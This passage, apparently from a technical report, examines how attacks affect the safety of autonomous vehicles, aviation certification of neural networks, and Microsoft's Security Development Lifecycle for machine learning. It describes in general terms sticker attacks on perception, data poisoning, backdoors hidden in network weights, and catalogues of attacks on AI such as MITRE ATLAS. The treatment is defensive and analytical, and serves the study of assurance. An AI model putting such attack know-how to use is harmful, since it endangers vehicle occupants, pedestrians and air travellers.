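A cart that meets 200 people a day would miss one about every 500 days. Now suppose that an attacker interferes with a fraction a of these encounters and succeeds in a fraction s of the attempts. The chance of a miss becomes

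P = (1 − a)·p + a·s

If the attacker interferes with one encounter in 1,000 and succeeds nine times out of ten, P is about 91 in 100,000, and the cart misses someone every five or six days. Almost all of P comes from a·s, so making the sensors ten times more reliable would lower P only to about 90 in 100,000.

Test drives can be used to estimate p but not a, which depends on who wants to cause harm. The success rate s is also hard to find in published research. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Cho and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on autonomous vehicles, describes many physical attacks on perception but much less work on how those attacks affect control of the vehicle. An attack that works on perception may still fail to affect control. When Wang and colleagues tried sticker attacks on production cars, most of them failed.

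The multiplication also requires the safety barriers to fail independently. In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues warned that attacks are likely to undermine this independence. In the cart's planner, for example, someone who falsifies the data after the camera and lidar results are combined gets past both sensors at once. The calculation also treats all encounters alike, but an attacker can choose the worst moment, such as when the cart is crossing a junction.

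The risk is greater for a fleet because a flaw in shared software affects every vehicle, whereas random faults tend to affect one at a time. Adelard's *Road ecosystems* describes a fleet of malfunctioning vehicles bringing a city to a standstill as a credible threat.

The proposed remedy for false braking, which is to brake only after a brake signal in three successive frames, works better against accidents than against attacks. Suppose that a false signal occurs in one frame in 1,000. If errors in successive frames were independent, three in a row would occur once in a billion frames. The real benefit would be smaller, since the conditions that cause an error in one frame often persist into the next. The rule hardly helps against an attacker, because someone who can send one false signal can probably send three. It also delays real braking. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames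 takes 0.2 seconds, in which a cart moving at 5 metres per second travels a further metre.

### One analysis or two

HAZOP analysts follow the data that pass between components, while analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) follow control actions, commands such as "brake". They start from the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian, and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, they consider when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon or too late. They then look for scenarios that could lead to each dangerous command. In the security extension, STPA-Sec, these scenarios include deliberate interference. For the cart, they would find that braking in the middle of a junction is dangerous even if every component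 works as its designers intended. STPA is good at finding such cases, while a HAZOP links each cause to a particular interface, which makes it easier to decide where to put a safeguard. The TIGARS team left comparing STPA-Sec with the security-informed HAZOP for later work.

Both approaches can cover accidents and attacks in a single analysis. Bloomfield and colleagues intended their 2013 method to add security to an existing safety case. In *SAFE and Secure* (2017), Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff designed a new hazard analysis with security built in.

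Organisations can also keep separate safety and security analyses and coordinate them. PAS 11281, a code of practice from the British standards body BSI, covers security risks that could make connected vehicles, and the systems around them, unsafe. Adelard was the technical author of the government-commissioned first edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018). A revised edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), came out in April. The stated aim is to integrate security into safety, but BSI divides the work between two groups of staff. Broadly, security managers identify the threat, the vulnerability and possible remedies, while safety managers assess the consequences and manage the risk, though BSI says this division is not fixed.

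Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a merged analysis makes commercial sense because customers do not want to pay twice for assurance. Customers want even less to discover late in a project that a safety measure conflicts with a security measure, because the engineers may then have to redesign the system. The cart's brakes illustrate the technical case. A safety engineer working alone might be satisfied with a rule that requires several brake signals in a row, but a security specialist in the same meeting would ask who can send them.

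One argument for coordinated analyses is that safety and security overlap only partly. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves divided the issues into those that concern only safety, only security, or both. The theft of passengers' travel records from a taxi would be a serious security failure, but a team that starts from physical harm could easily overlook it. Security specialists also need to examine particular attacks in more detail than a joint meeting allows, and two teams can catch each other's mistakes.

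Few people are equally good at safety and security. McDermid (2025) writes in *AI Safety and Security* that the two disciplines have not been well integrated, although engineers have long known that security flaws can affect safety. The TIGARS team called for more training because much of the analysis depends on expert judgement.

For a vehicle like the cart, it seems better to list the hazards from accidents and attacks together, then have specialists study the attacks. The joint list takes little work for a small system, and it reveals conflicts, such as the one over the brakes, while the design can still change. The seven-step assessment fits this order because its detailed attack scenarios come after the preliminary analysis. The evidence is thin, however, because TIGARS does not compare the merged HAZOP with separate analyses of the same cart, and Adelard helped to develop the method,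 write the code of practice and carry out the study.

### Words, secrets and changing threats

Safety and security specialists often use the same word for different things. Security specialists use "integrity" to mean protection from unauthorised changes, while safety specialists use it to mean a level of dependability. A braking system assessed on the assumption that faults are random could meet a high safety integrity level and still accept a forged command. If the hazard log contains only "integrity: high", each group may think that the other's concern is covered. Bloomfield and colleagues called for a common language, or even a formal shared set of concepts.

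It is harder to decide how much of a safety case to keep secret. A safety case is persuasive because reviewers can inspect its argument and evidence, but an attacker may learn from the same document which sensors have no backup. The 2013 paper therefore adds claims about confidentiality to the safety case and extends them to information about the development project and its tools. It also suggests issuing the case at different levels of detail for different readers. That helps with publication, but the people who decide whether the system is safe still need the full version. A vehicle's safety also should not depend on a secret design, since the attacker the TIGARS team assumes could buy a vehicle and take it apart.

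The order of development is also an obstacle. Bloomfield and colleagues expected developers of autonomous vehicles to get the functions working first and add assurance and security gradually. The cart followed this pattern, and when the team applied PAS 11281, they found that its development had dealt with security only in a preliminary way. They thought industry would find the code of practice challenging too, although a more mature vehicle might have done better. Getting the functions working first is understandable in a prototype, but by the time security specialists join, the designers may already have chosen a network on which any component can send a brake signal.

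Threats keep changing after release. Safety engineers are used to parts that wear out at a fairly predictable rate, but a security measure can suddenly become ineffective when someone publishes a new attack. Once the attack is known, the safety case may rest on an assumption about attackers that is no longer true, even though the vehicle has not changed. Bloomfield and colleagues warned in 2013 that such sudden losses of protection could shorten the useful life of equipment.

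A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that important new attacks appear at random, λ times a year on average, and that engineers revise the safety case every T years. The share of the time for which the case is up to date is

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If three new attacks appear each year and the engineers revise the case annually (again, invented figures), the case is up to date only about 32% of the time. If they instead start a revision as soon as each attack becomes known, and finish within a month, the figure rises to about 80%. *Impact of security on safety*, by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, recommends reviewing the hazard analysis periodically during operation, and also whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats or vulnerabilities appears. The second kind of review requires somebody to watch for new attacks as long as the vehicle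 is in use, and the maker has to keep people who understand the original analysis.

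## Certifying learned components in civil aviation

The builders of the golf cart could test it without following any automotive standard, but an aircraft maker needs a type certificate, which regulators grant only after reviewing evidence that the design is safe. The regulators are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both plan to allow learned components in aircraft gradually, but much of the evidence they require depends on a person having designed the software and being able to explain it.

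### How ordinary airborne software wins approval

Manufacturers have to show that they understand their designs and have mastered the tools and processes behind them, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), a paper by security specialists at several American aerospace companies. The accepted standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). Engineers work out how serious a failure of each function could be and give the software a matching design assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure would not affect safety.

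Engineers show that they wrote down what the software should do, built it from those requirements and checked the result. Higher assurance levels require more evidence of this, but no level requires engineers to measure how often the software fails.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, applies the V-model in seven stages. The first three cover the requirements for the aircraft, then a system, then an item (one piece of software or hardware). The fourth is the item's design. In the last three, engineers verify the item, the system and the aircraft, in that order.

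For example, the aircraft requirement for a camera system that warns a pilot of other aircraft might be 20 seconds' warning of a light aircraft on a collision course (all numbers here are invented). If the two aircraft close at 100 metres per second, the system has to detect the other one at 2,000 metres. At that distance, a 10-metre wingspan covers an angle of 5 milliradians. If each pixel of the camera covers a quarter of a milliradian, the software item has to detect an aircraft 20 pixels wide. A reviewer can check every step with simple arithmetic. A programmer would then write routines to find such an object, each to meet a stated requirement.

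Traceability is the documented link from each requirement to the part that implements it and the test that checks it. Reviewers can follow these links forward to find requirements that nobody has implemented, and backward from the code to find functions that nobody asked for, which may be left over from an earlier version or inserted by a saboteur.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

If the camera system uses a neural network, the chain of requirements ends at the 20-pixel requirement. The FAA explains that the designer can't derive lower-level requirements that describe the network, because the lower-level requirements are the network. It may consist of thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and no individual weight has its own requirement.

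Engineers can still trace the code that runs the network on its chip back to the network's definition. This lets them show that the aircraft carries exactly the network that came out of training, but not that training produced the right one. The reverse check, which looks for unexplained parts, also fails because every weight is unexplained, including any that serve a backdoor.

In her July 2026 keynote, *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw cites a related argument by the safety engineer Philip Koopman that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. The V-model needs a rigorous check wherever one level meets the next, and different suppliers often build the parts on either side. A company that buys a detector needs to know what it will do, and it is hard to build on a detector known only to be usually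 right.

Shaw adds that the statistical foundation of large language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. She is mainly concerned with generative AI, while the first networks on aircraft will probably be much smaller and do one fixed job. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) notes, however, that a network with fixed weights can be fully deterministic, giving the same answer whenever it receives the same image. The difficulty is predicting its answer to a new image, which depends on how that image relates to the training data.

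Koopman's argument still holds after the correction if "probabilistic" describes the evidence rather than the network. Engineers can report that the detector found 99.9% of the aircraft in a test set, but the maker of the warning display can't know from that figure whether the detector will find the next aircraft.

Regulators accept failure probabilities for hardware. Engineers can use records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump fails, and a second pump protects against the failure of the first. A second copy of a neural network that detects aircraft adds little protection, because both copies will miss the same aircraft in the same image.

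Shaw wants engineers to state how confident they are that software is fit for its purpose, rather than ask whether it is simply correct. The required confidence should rise with the consequences of failure and the degree of automation. She proposes recording the value of each system property, how credible that value is and where it came from. For example, the entry for the camera might give a detection rate of 99.9%, with medium credibility, based on test flights in summer. Although recording confidence does not increase it, these entries would stop a supplier from presenting a measurement as a guarantee.

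She also warns that engineers validate data less often than code. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its last code release in February, but the July file contained only data. This habit would be worse for a learned component, because data determine most of what it does.

### What testing can establish

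Engineers who can't inspect a design can test it harder, and the FAA suggests extensive stress tests of the network itself, followed by tests of the system and the aircraft. Some simple arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

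(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the component fails at most once in 1,000 tests on average. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound weakens to about one in 630, and they would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no further failures, to get back to one in 1,000.

The same rule works for flight hours, and the table applies it to the customary targets for large aeroplanes. These targets cover failures of aircraft systems, and DO-178C doesn't set a failure rate for software.

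| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Customary limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3,000,000,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Ten thousand airliners, each flying ten hours a day, would take about 82 years to log three billion hours. A hundred such aircraft could log 300,000 hours in 300 days. Testing alone might therefore support a learned component at level C or D, but not at level A. This is less of a problem for ordinary software, because its engineers can also point to requirements, reviews and traceability. Much of that evidence is missing for a network, so its certification has to rely more on tests.

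The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, but they show one encounter in one kind of weather, so they are closer to one test than to 3,000. A retrained version has new weights and may fail where the old one did not, so engineers can't simply add its hours to the old version's.

A conventional program can reduce reliance on the network by monitoring its output and taking over when the output crosses a set limit. The FAA wants research on this method, called runtime assurance, and asks why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safe performance. Perhaps the backup is safe but crude. The program must also be able to detect the network's errors. If it checks only whether the output is plausible, it won't detect an aircraft that the network has missed.

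None of this arithmetic bounds what happens when an attacker chooses the inputs. The figure 3/n holds for inputs that turn up in service about as often as they did in the tests. If M is the largest factor by which an attacker can make any input more common than it was in the tests, then

P(failure under attack) ≤ M · P(failure in tests)

With M = 1,000, a bound of one in 1,000 becomes a bound of 1, which is uninformative. If the attacker uses an input that the tests could never have contained, M has no limit. Suppose a painted pattern blinds the detector and would appear by chance once in a trillion flight hours. Three billion hours of testing would have about a 0.3% chance of encountering it, but someone who knows the pattern can paint it on a drone in an afternoon. A red team's failed attacks don't make the formula valid either, because the next attacker may use a method the team never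 tried.

Under aviation's security standards, DO-326A and DO-356A, analysts identify the threats to an aircraft or system and set a security assurance level, with level 3 for the more severe threats. Engineers must then show that they have minimized vulnerabilities, deliberate or accidental, in the system's design and development. This approach is much better suited to dealing with attackers than a failure rate is, provided that the analysts know which threats a learned component introduces.

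### The American and European roadmaps

The FAA bases its plan on a distinction between *learned* and *learning* systems. A learned system finishes its training before it enters service and then stays fixed. Its maker can collect data in flight and train an improved version, but each version needs its own safety assurance before use. A learning system keeps changing in service, so nobody can approve every version of it. Regulators would have to approve the learning process instead, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification. The FAA treats this as a lower-priority research topic. EASA calls learning in service incompatible with current certification processes.

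The restriction to learned systems also helps with security, since an attacker can't use in-flight inputs to change a fixed network. But if the manufacturer trains the next version on images collected in service, an attacker who controls what the cameras record can still influence that version.

The FAA also wants to gain experience gradually, starting where a failure would do little harm. Experimental aircraft and small drones can come before scheduled passenger flights, and minor functions before critical ones. For each early project, the applicant and the FAA use a document called an issue paper to agree on the evidence required, and the FAA later turns the lessons into general guidance. It wrote in 2024 that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It expected work on systems that keep learning in operation to stay at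 the discovery stage for more than three years.

The uses of machine learning that the FAA wants to study first differ in how hard they are to check. In one, a neural network replaces equations that would take too long to solve in flight. Engineers can often check its answers by solving the equations on the ground. Recognising images or perceiving the aircraft's surroundings is harder to check because no formula gives the right answer.

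The FAA and NASA are also exploring an alternative to the broken chain. The applicant would argue that the system has three general properties. *Intent* means that the stated behaviour is the behaviour people want, *correctness* means that the system behaves as stated, and *innocuity* means that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge. A backdoor clearly violates innocuity, so the framework could cover attacks, but the FAA does not use it that way.

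The FAA's roadmap contains almost nothing about security. It cites a presidential order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and notes that existing AI research covers security as well as safety, but none of its seven guiding principles or scheduled milestones deals with attackers. The FAA handles the security of aircraft systems separately, through special conditions for each project until a general rule is ready. That would justify the omission only if the separate process covered training data, and aerospace companies say it does not.

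EASA's roadmap, published in May 2023, classifies systems by how much they do without a person. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work in a team with them, and level 3 systems act largely on their own. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. Industry forecasts in the roadmap put the first level 1 approvals in 2025, level 2 around 2035 and full autonomy after 2050.

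EASA proposes *learning assurance*, which uses control over the data to partly make up for the lost traceability. Engineers can't link weights to the requirement for a 20-pixel aircraft, but they can show that the training and test images include aircraft of that size in haze, against cloud and in front of a low sun. The images have to cover the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is designed to work properly.

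EASA acknowledges that the operational design domain is hard to capture when inputs vary in many ways at once. If ten conditions matter, such as haze and the angle of the sun, and each has five settings, there are nearly 9.8 million combinations. No collection of images will contain them all, so engineers also need grounds to believe that the network will handle the missing combinations. EASA mentions mathematical proofs as one possibility but notes that they are hard to scale up. It also has a separate category of measures for the risk that remains when nobody can explain the network well enough.

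EASA asks for considerably more on security than the FAA does. Every application has to include both a safety assessment and a security assessment, which continue through the life of the system. How critical an application is, and therefore how much of the other guidance applies, depends on both. This is close to the security-informed safety that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed. EASA also names data poisoning as a new kind of vulnerability.

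EASA's remedy, however, was still mostly a plan in 2023. The agency wrote that engineers needed to understand such vulnerabilities better and define specific controls for them. The need is greater under EASA's method than under the old one. If the data set stands in for part of the requirements, anyone who tampers with the data in effect changes the requirements, and later checks may confirm that the network meets the altered version.

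### The request to include attacks in the first standard

Regulators leave many details to industry standards. In 2019, SAE International, which writes engineering standards, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee on AI, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. Its first publication, SAE's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared existing standards with how people develop machine learning and described what a new standard would require.

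In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association complained that the standards being developed protected against unintentional errors but not against intentional ones or attacks. It asked the joint committee to start on security immediately and include it in the first issue of the standard. It wanted this to cover models on aircraft and on the ground, as well as the environment in which developers train them.

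The Association argues that existing standards may protect the finished software on an aircraft but not everything that went into developing it. Training data, for example, could be poisoned years before the first flight. An attacker might also copy a deployed model, study it and use that knowledge to influence later training, or create conditions in which the aircraft never uses the model. The Association found no equivalent security standard for ground software, such as air traffic control programs, whether or not it uses AI.

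The European Part-IS rules, which became fully applicable in February 2026, fill part of the gap by requiring aviation organisations to protect their own operations against information security threats that could affect safety. The rules seem to cover the computers a manufacturer uses to train models. But these duties are general, and don't specify how an engineer should check a data set for poisoning or what evidence would satisfy a regulator.

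The companies had a commercial reason to ask for more rules. They wrote that without an agreed method, it may be impossible to show that an application is secure, and then no regulator can approve it. They also noticed that the FAA's draft roadmap did not specifically address cybersecurity. The final version, published five months later, did not either.

The committee's next publication, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), is a taxonomy, and SAE states that it is not meant to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. The standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, was still a draft when committee members presented it at an FAA meeting in August 2025. Their slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), list information security as out of scope for the standard's first issue.

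The draft also covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and only up to level C. Engineers treat the model and the data processing it needs as one "machine learning constituent", and apply conventional standards to everything outside it. Requirements for performance and data quality come from the system level, and engineers must meet more objectives when a possible failure is more serious.

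The limit at level C is about where testing stops being practical in the table above. It also restricts the damage an attacker can do through the component, because the worst effect of a failure is the same whether a bug or a saboteur causes it. This protection is weaker against attacks on many aircraft, because analysts normally assess one failure at a time. A false warning in one cockpit may be major but not catastrophic, and the assessment may not cover an attacker who causes false warnings across a whole fleet.

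In the SAE International and EUROCAE slides, the draft treats the hardware that supports the model, including sensors and data links, as "random hardware". This assumption would be hard to keep in a security analysis because forged data would break it, as with the golf cart.

The committee responded in part in July 2025, seventeen months after the request, when WG-114 approved a subgroup on information security, SG9. A month later, SG9 was still writing its charter and planned to begin with a gap analysis. In December, the Aerospace Industries Association's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) acknowledged the subgroup but concluded that "cybersecurity needs more attention" in aviation's discussions of AI.

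The standard has also been delayed. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. It listed the same status and target date for a separate report on information security concerns in AI-based aviation systems.

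The request had therefore not been met by the end of October 2026. The committee could still change the text before publication, but the separate report suggests that it has kept security out of the main standard. A report on concerns also comes much earlier than a standard. The committee published its general statement of concerns in 2021, and more than five years later it had not finished the standard meant to address them. A security standard could take less time because SG9 can build on existing work, but it could easily be years away.

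There is a case for publishing issue 1 without security requirements, because adding a new subject to a document with 1,800 comments would have delayed it further, and companies need some agreed method for the simpler uses. But manufacturers may settle their data collection and training processes under issue 1 and then have to rebuild them when security requirements arrive. Including security in issue 1, as the Association asked, would have avoided this.

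According to AVweb's news report *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026), EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by the time of the report. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. This matters because the EU's AI Act applies to civil aviation mainly through such sector rules, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. In June 2026, EASA also extended its guidance to level 3 systems, a step its 2023 plan had scheduled for 2025.

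AVweb reports that the first proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics, so it is unclear what it requires on security. EASA's 2023 roadmap made a security assessment compulsory, so the final rules may well do the same, but EASA expected to rely on the joint committee's standard for the details. If issue 1 appears as drafted, manufacturers will have an agreed method for showing that a network performs well enough at level C, but they will have to work out with the regulator, project by project, what evidence would show that nobody tampered with its training.

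## Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle applied to machine learning

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is a set of security activities attached to each stage of software development. Microsoft designed it with attackers in mind, whereas the aviation committee has to add them to a process designed around accidents. In 2020, a group of Microsoft engineers listed twelve places where machine learning had no good equivalent for what the SDL requires.

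### From a worm to a required process

In July 2001, Microsoft learned of Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers). Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs* cites a news report that the worm infected more than 300,000 Windows computers within two weeks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) explains that the worm exploited an error in one line of code in Microsoft's web server, which ran by default. The error allowed a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than a block of memory can hold and uses the excess to take control.

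A second worm, Nimda, followed the same year. In January 2002, Bill Gates wrote to all employees that customers' security had to come first. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that Microsoft then stopped developing any new software for two months, but reports from the time describe a smaller halt. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) reported a one-month suspension of work on Windows .NET Server, which Microsoft later sold as Windows Server 2003. According to a timeline in eWeek, more than 70 development teams left their projects for security training in February, and Microsoft delayed the server's release in March. TechSpective's *The Business World Owes A Lot To Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014) puts the number of developers trained at nearly 10,000. The suspension may well have stretched to two months, but the evidence that it covered the whole company is weak.

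Windows Server 2003 was already in its last round of testing, so engineers had to rush security work they should have done throughout the project. The SDL spread this work over the whole schedule. Steve Lipner, who helped run the programme, recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior management authorised it about two years after the memo.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the stages. When a product team starts planning, a central security team assigns it an adviser. During design, the product team draws up a threat model by listing what the software has to protect and the interfaces through which someone could reach it, estimating the risk of each attack, and choosing countermeasures. During coding, engineers review one another's work and run static analysis, which searches code for flaws without running it. They also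 *fuzz* the program, feeding it malformed inputs to see whether it breaks. While customers try a test version, the team reviews the code again, including code from earlier releases.

Two to six months before the software is finished, the central team carries out a Final Security Review. After release, engineers trace reported vulnerabilities to their causes and may change the tools or the training to prevent similar mistakes. By 2005, Microsoft was making all this compulsory for software that connects to a network, handles personal data or runs in organisations, though games for very young children were exempt.

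Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the Security Development Lifecycle. It rated penetration testing, in which people try to break into the finished product, much lower as a way of making software secure. If testers find many holes in the final review, Lipner and Howard want the developers to return to the earlier stage where those holes were missed. That advice is hard to apply to machine learning, where developers have to rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

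### What the falling counts can prove

Siva Kumar and colleagues cite figures showing that, after Microsoft introduced the SDL, reported vulnerabilities fell 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista and 91% from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. Lipner and Howard had earlier compared Windows 2000 with Windows Server 2003, the first operating system built with most of the SDL, by counting the security bulletins for each in the year after its release. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives the totals as 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. If each bulletin had been equally likely to concern either system, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

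Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but other explanations remain. Let N be the number of vulnerabilities in a product and q the share that outsiders find and report in a given period. The reported count is V = N·q, so for an old version 1 and a new version 2

V₂/V₁ = (N₂/N₁) · (q₂/q₁)

For Vista the left side is 0.55. If outsiders found the same share of the flaws in both systems, Vista had 45% fewer flaws. If the share they found in Vista was only 55% as large, perhaps because fewer people used it and fewer researchers studied it, both systems had the same number of flaws. If better tools had raised the share by half, Vista would have had 63% fewer flaws, and the published figure would understate the improvement.

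Even a real fall in N may not have come from the SDL. Microsoft credited the SDL for the fall in Vista, but a column in Datamation described Vista as largely a rewrite of older Windows code, and a rewrite can remove old flaws under any process. When critics called the fall a fluke, Michael Howard of Microsoft, Lipner's co-author, replied that SQL Server had improved too. Two products are better evidence than one, but both came from the same company in the same years and benefited from the same new compilers and training.

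Lipner and Howard also compared equal periods before and after a security effort on the same product, using 24-month periods for SQL Server 2000 and 18-month periods for Exchange Server 2000. This avoids the problem of comparing different programs but introduces another, because by the second period outsiders had already found many of the easier flaws and Microsoft had fixed them.

The most useful comparison came from David Litchfield of NGS Software, who compared SQL Server with Oracle's database and is quoted in Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006). He credited the SDL for SQL Server's low vulnerability count and thought that Oracle, which seemed to have no such process, kept making the same basic mistakes. The two databases differed in much besides their development process, but Litchfield had looked at the kinds of mistakes as well as their number. Lipner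 and Howard called it premature to make conclusive claims. A proper trial would have required some teams to go without the SDL for a few years, which a company under attack was unlikely to allow.

For learned components, even this kind of evidence is hard to collect because nobody has settled what counts as one vulnerability. If a thousand sticker patterns can each hide a stop sign from a detector, they could be counted as one vulnerability or a thousand.

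### The interviews of 2020

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to a developer who built models and someone responsible for security, although in some places one person did both jobs. Every organisation knew of the SDL. Sixteen built models with standard toolkits such as TensorFlow, ten bought machine learning as a service, and two built their systems from scratch.

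All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI important, but few had done much about it. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only 5 of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Six, all of them large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst worried mainly about phishing and malware and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

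The paper's introduction puts the number of organisations without adequate tools at 25 of 28, but the results table supports 22 of 25. The larger figure may include the three government organisations that did not answer satisfactorily. The shares are almost equal (89% and 88%), so the slip hardly affects the finding.

The small sample matters more. If the 25 organisations had been chosen at random, finding three with adequate tools would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 31%. But they were not chosen at random. Most worked in fields such as finance, health and cybersecurity, most were American or European, and none was a start-up. People in security-sensitive fields are more likely to have thought about attacks, so the average company may have been even less prepared.

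When the interviewers asked which attack would hurt the organisation most, ten organisations chose data poisoning, six chose model theft and four chose backdoors. Another four chose model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct private training data. Three chose membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Only two chose evasion attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues rated a year later as the least neglected problem in the field. These answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one. The researchers suspect that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016, had made poisoning memorable. They also note that none of the organisations made cars or drones, which may explain why nobody chose physical attacks such as stickers.

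Many security analysts assumed that toolkits from companies such as Google and Facebook were already secure against these attacks. Customers of machine-learning services likewise expected the provider to handle security, so nobody handles it if the provider leaves it to whoever builds the product.

Later studies of practitioners found similar confusion. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed practitioners online and found fairly low awareness of security and privacy, which rose with years of work experience but not with academic education. *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) found in interviews that developers often confused attacks on models with ordinary security threats, but that they thought about security across the whole workflow, while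 most researchers concentrated on single models. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) supports this point about researchers. Of the 141 papers it reviewed, 52 were on threats, and 45 of those concerned attacks on data or models, while only seven concerned the rest of the system.

In a larger survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues found some real attacks on deployed systems. They surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) and concluded that research often assumes attackers know more than they usually could. None of these studies repeated the 2020 questions with the same kind of sample, so they can't show whether the share without adequate tools has fallen.

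### The twelve gaps

Siva Kumar and colleagues sorted the gaps by when they arise. The first five rows of the table concern development, the next three deployment, and the last four a system under attack.

| Gap | Practice for ordinary software | What they wanted for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of attacks | MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques | Attacks on models in the same database |
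| Secure coding | Written rules for languages such as C and Python | Examples of secure and insecure ML code |
| Code analysis | Tools that look for flaws with or without running the program | Tools that attack a model, and tools that find flaws before it runs |
| Logging | Security events sent to a central system | Records that let an analyst trace an attack on a model |
| Detection | Rules that analysts share in a common format | Shareable rules for attacks on models |
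| Release checks | Security tools that run on every build | Automatic attacks on every new model |
| Red-teaming | An independent team that attacks the product | The same for models |
| Transparency centres | Secure sites where outsiders inspect source code | Inspection of ML platforms, services and models on devices |
| Tracking and scoring | A public identifier (CVE) and a severity score for each vulnerability | The same for flaws in models |
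| Incident response | Find the affected machines and isolate them | A way to isolate one model without breaking what depends on it |
| Forensics | Examine the isolated machine for the cause | Agreement on what to keep: model file, queries, training data, logs |
| Remediation | Install a patch | A way to correct a model and check the result |

Progress has been most visible on the catalogue of attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has published ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, since June 2021. ATLAS complements ATT&CK but is separate from it, so analysts did not get quite the single view that Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. EC-Council, a security training company, gives later totals of 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.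 Many of the additions concern agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to identify the techniques that attackers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, relied on most.

Some attacks have worked only in research, so a defender can't tell from a long list which ones to worry about. MITRE now labels each technique in ATLAS with the strength of the evidence for its use. ATLAS is also incomplete. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. A language model did much of the extraction, so the number of threats missing from ATLAS is uncertain. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks,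 yet in April it rated ATLAS "Assess", meaning worth exploring but not yet a default choice.

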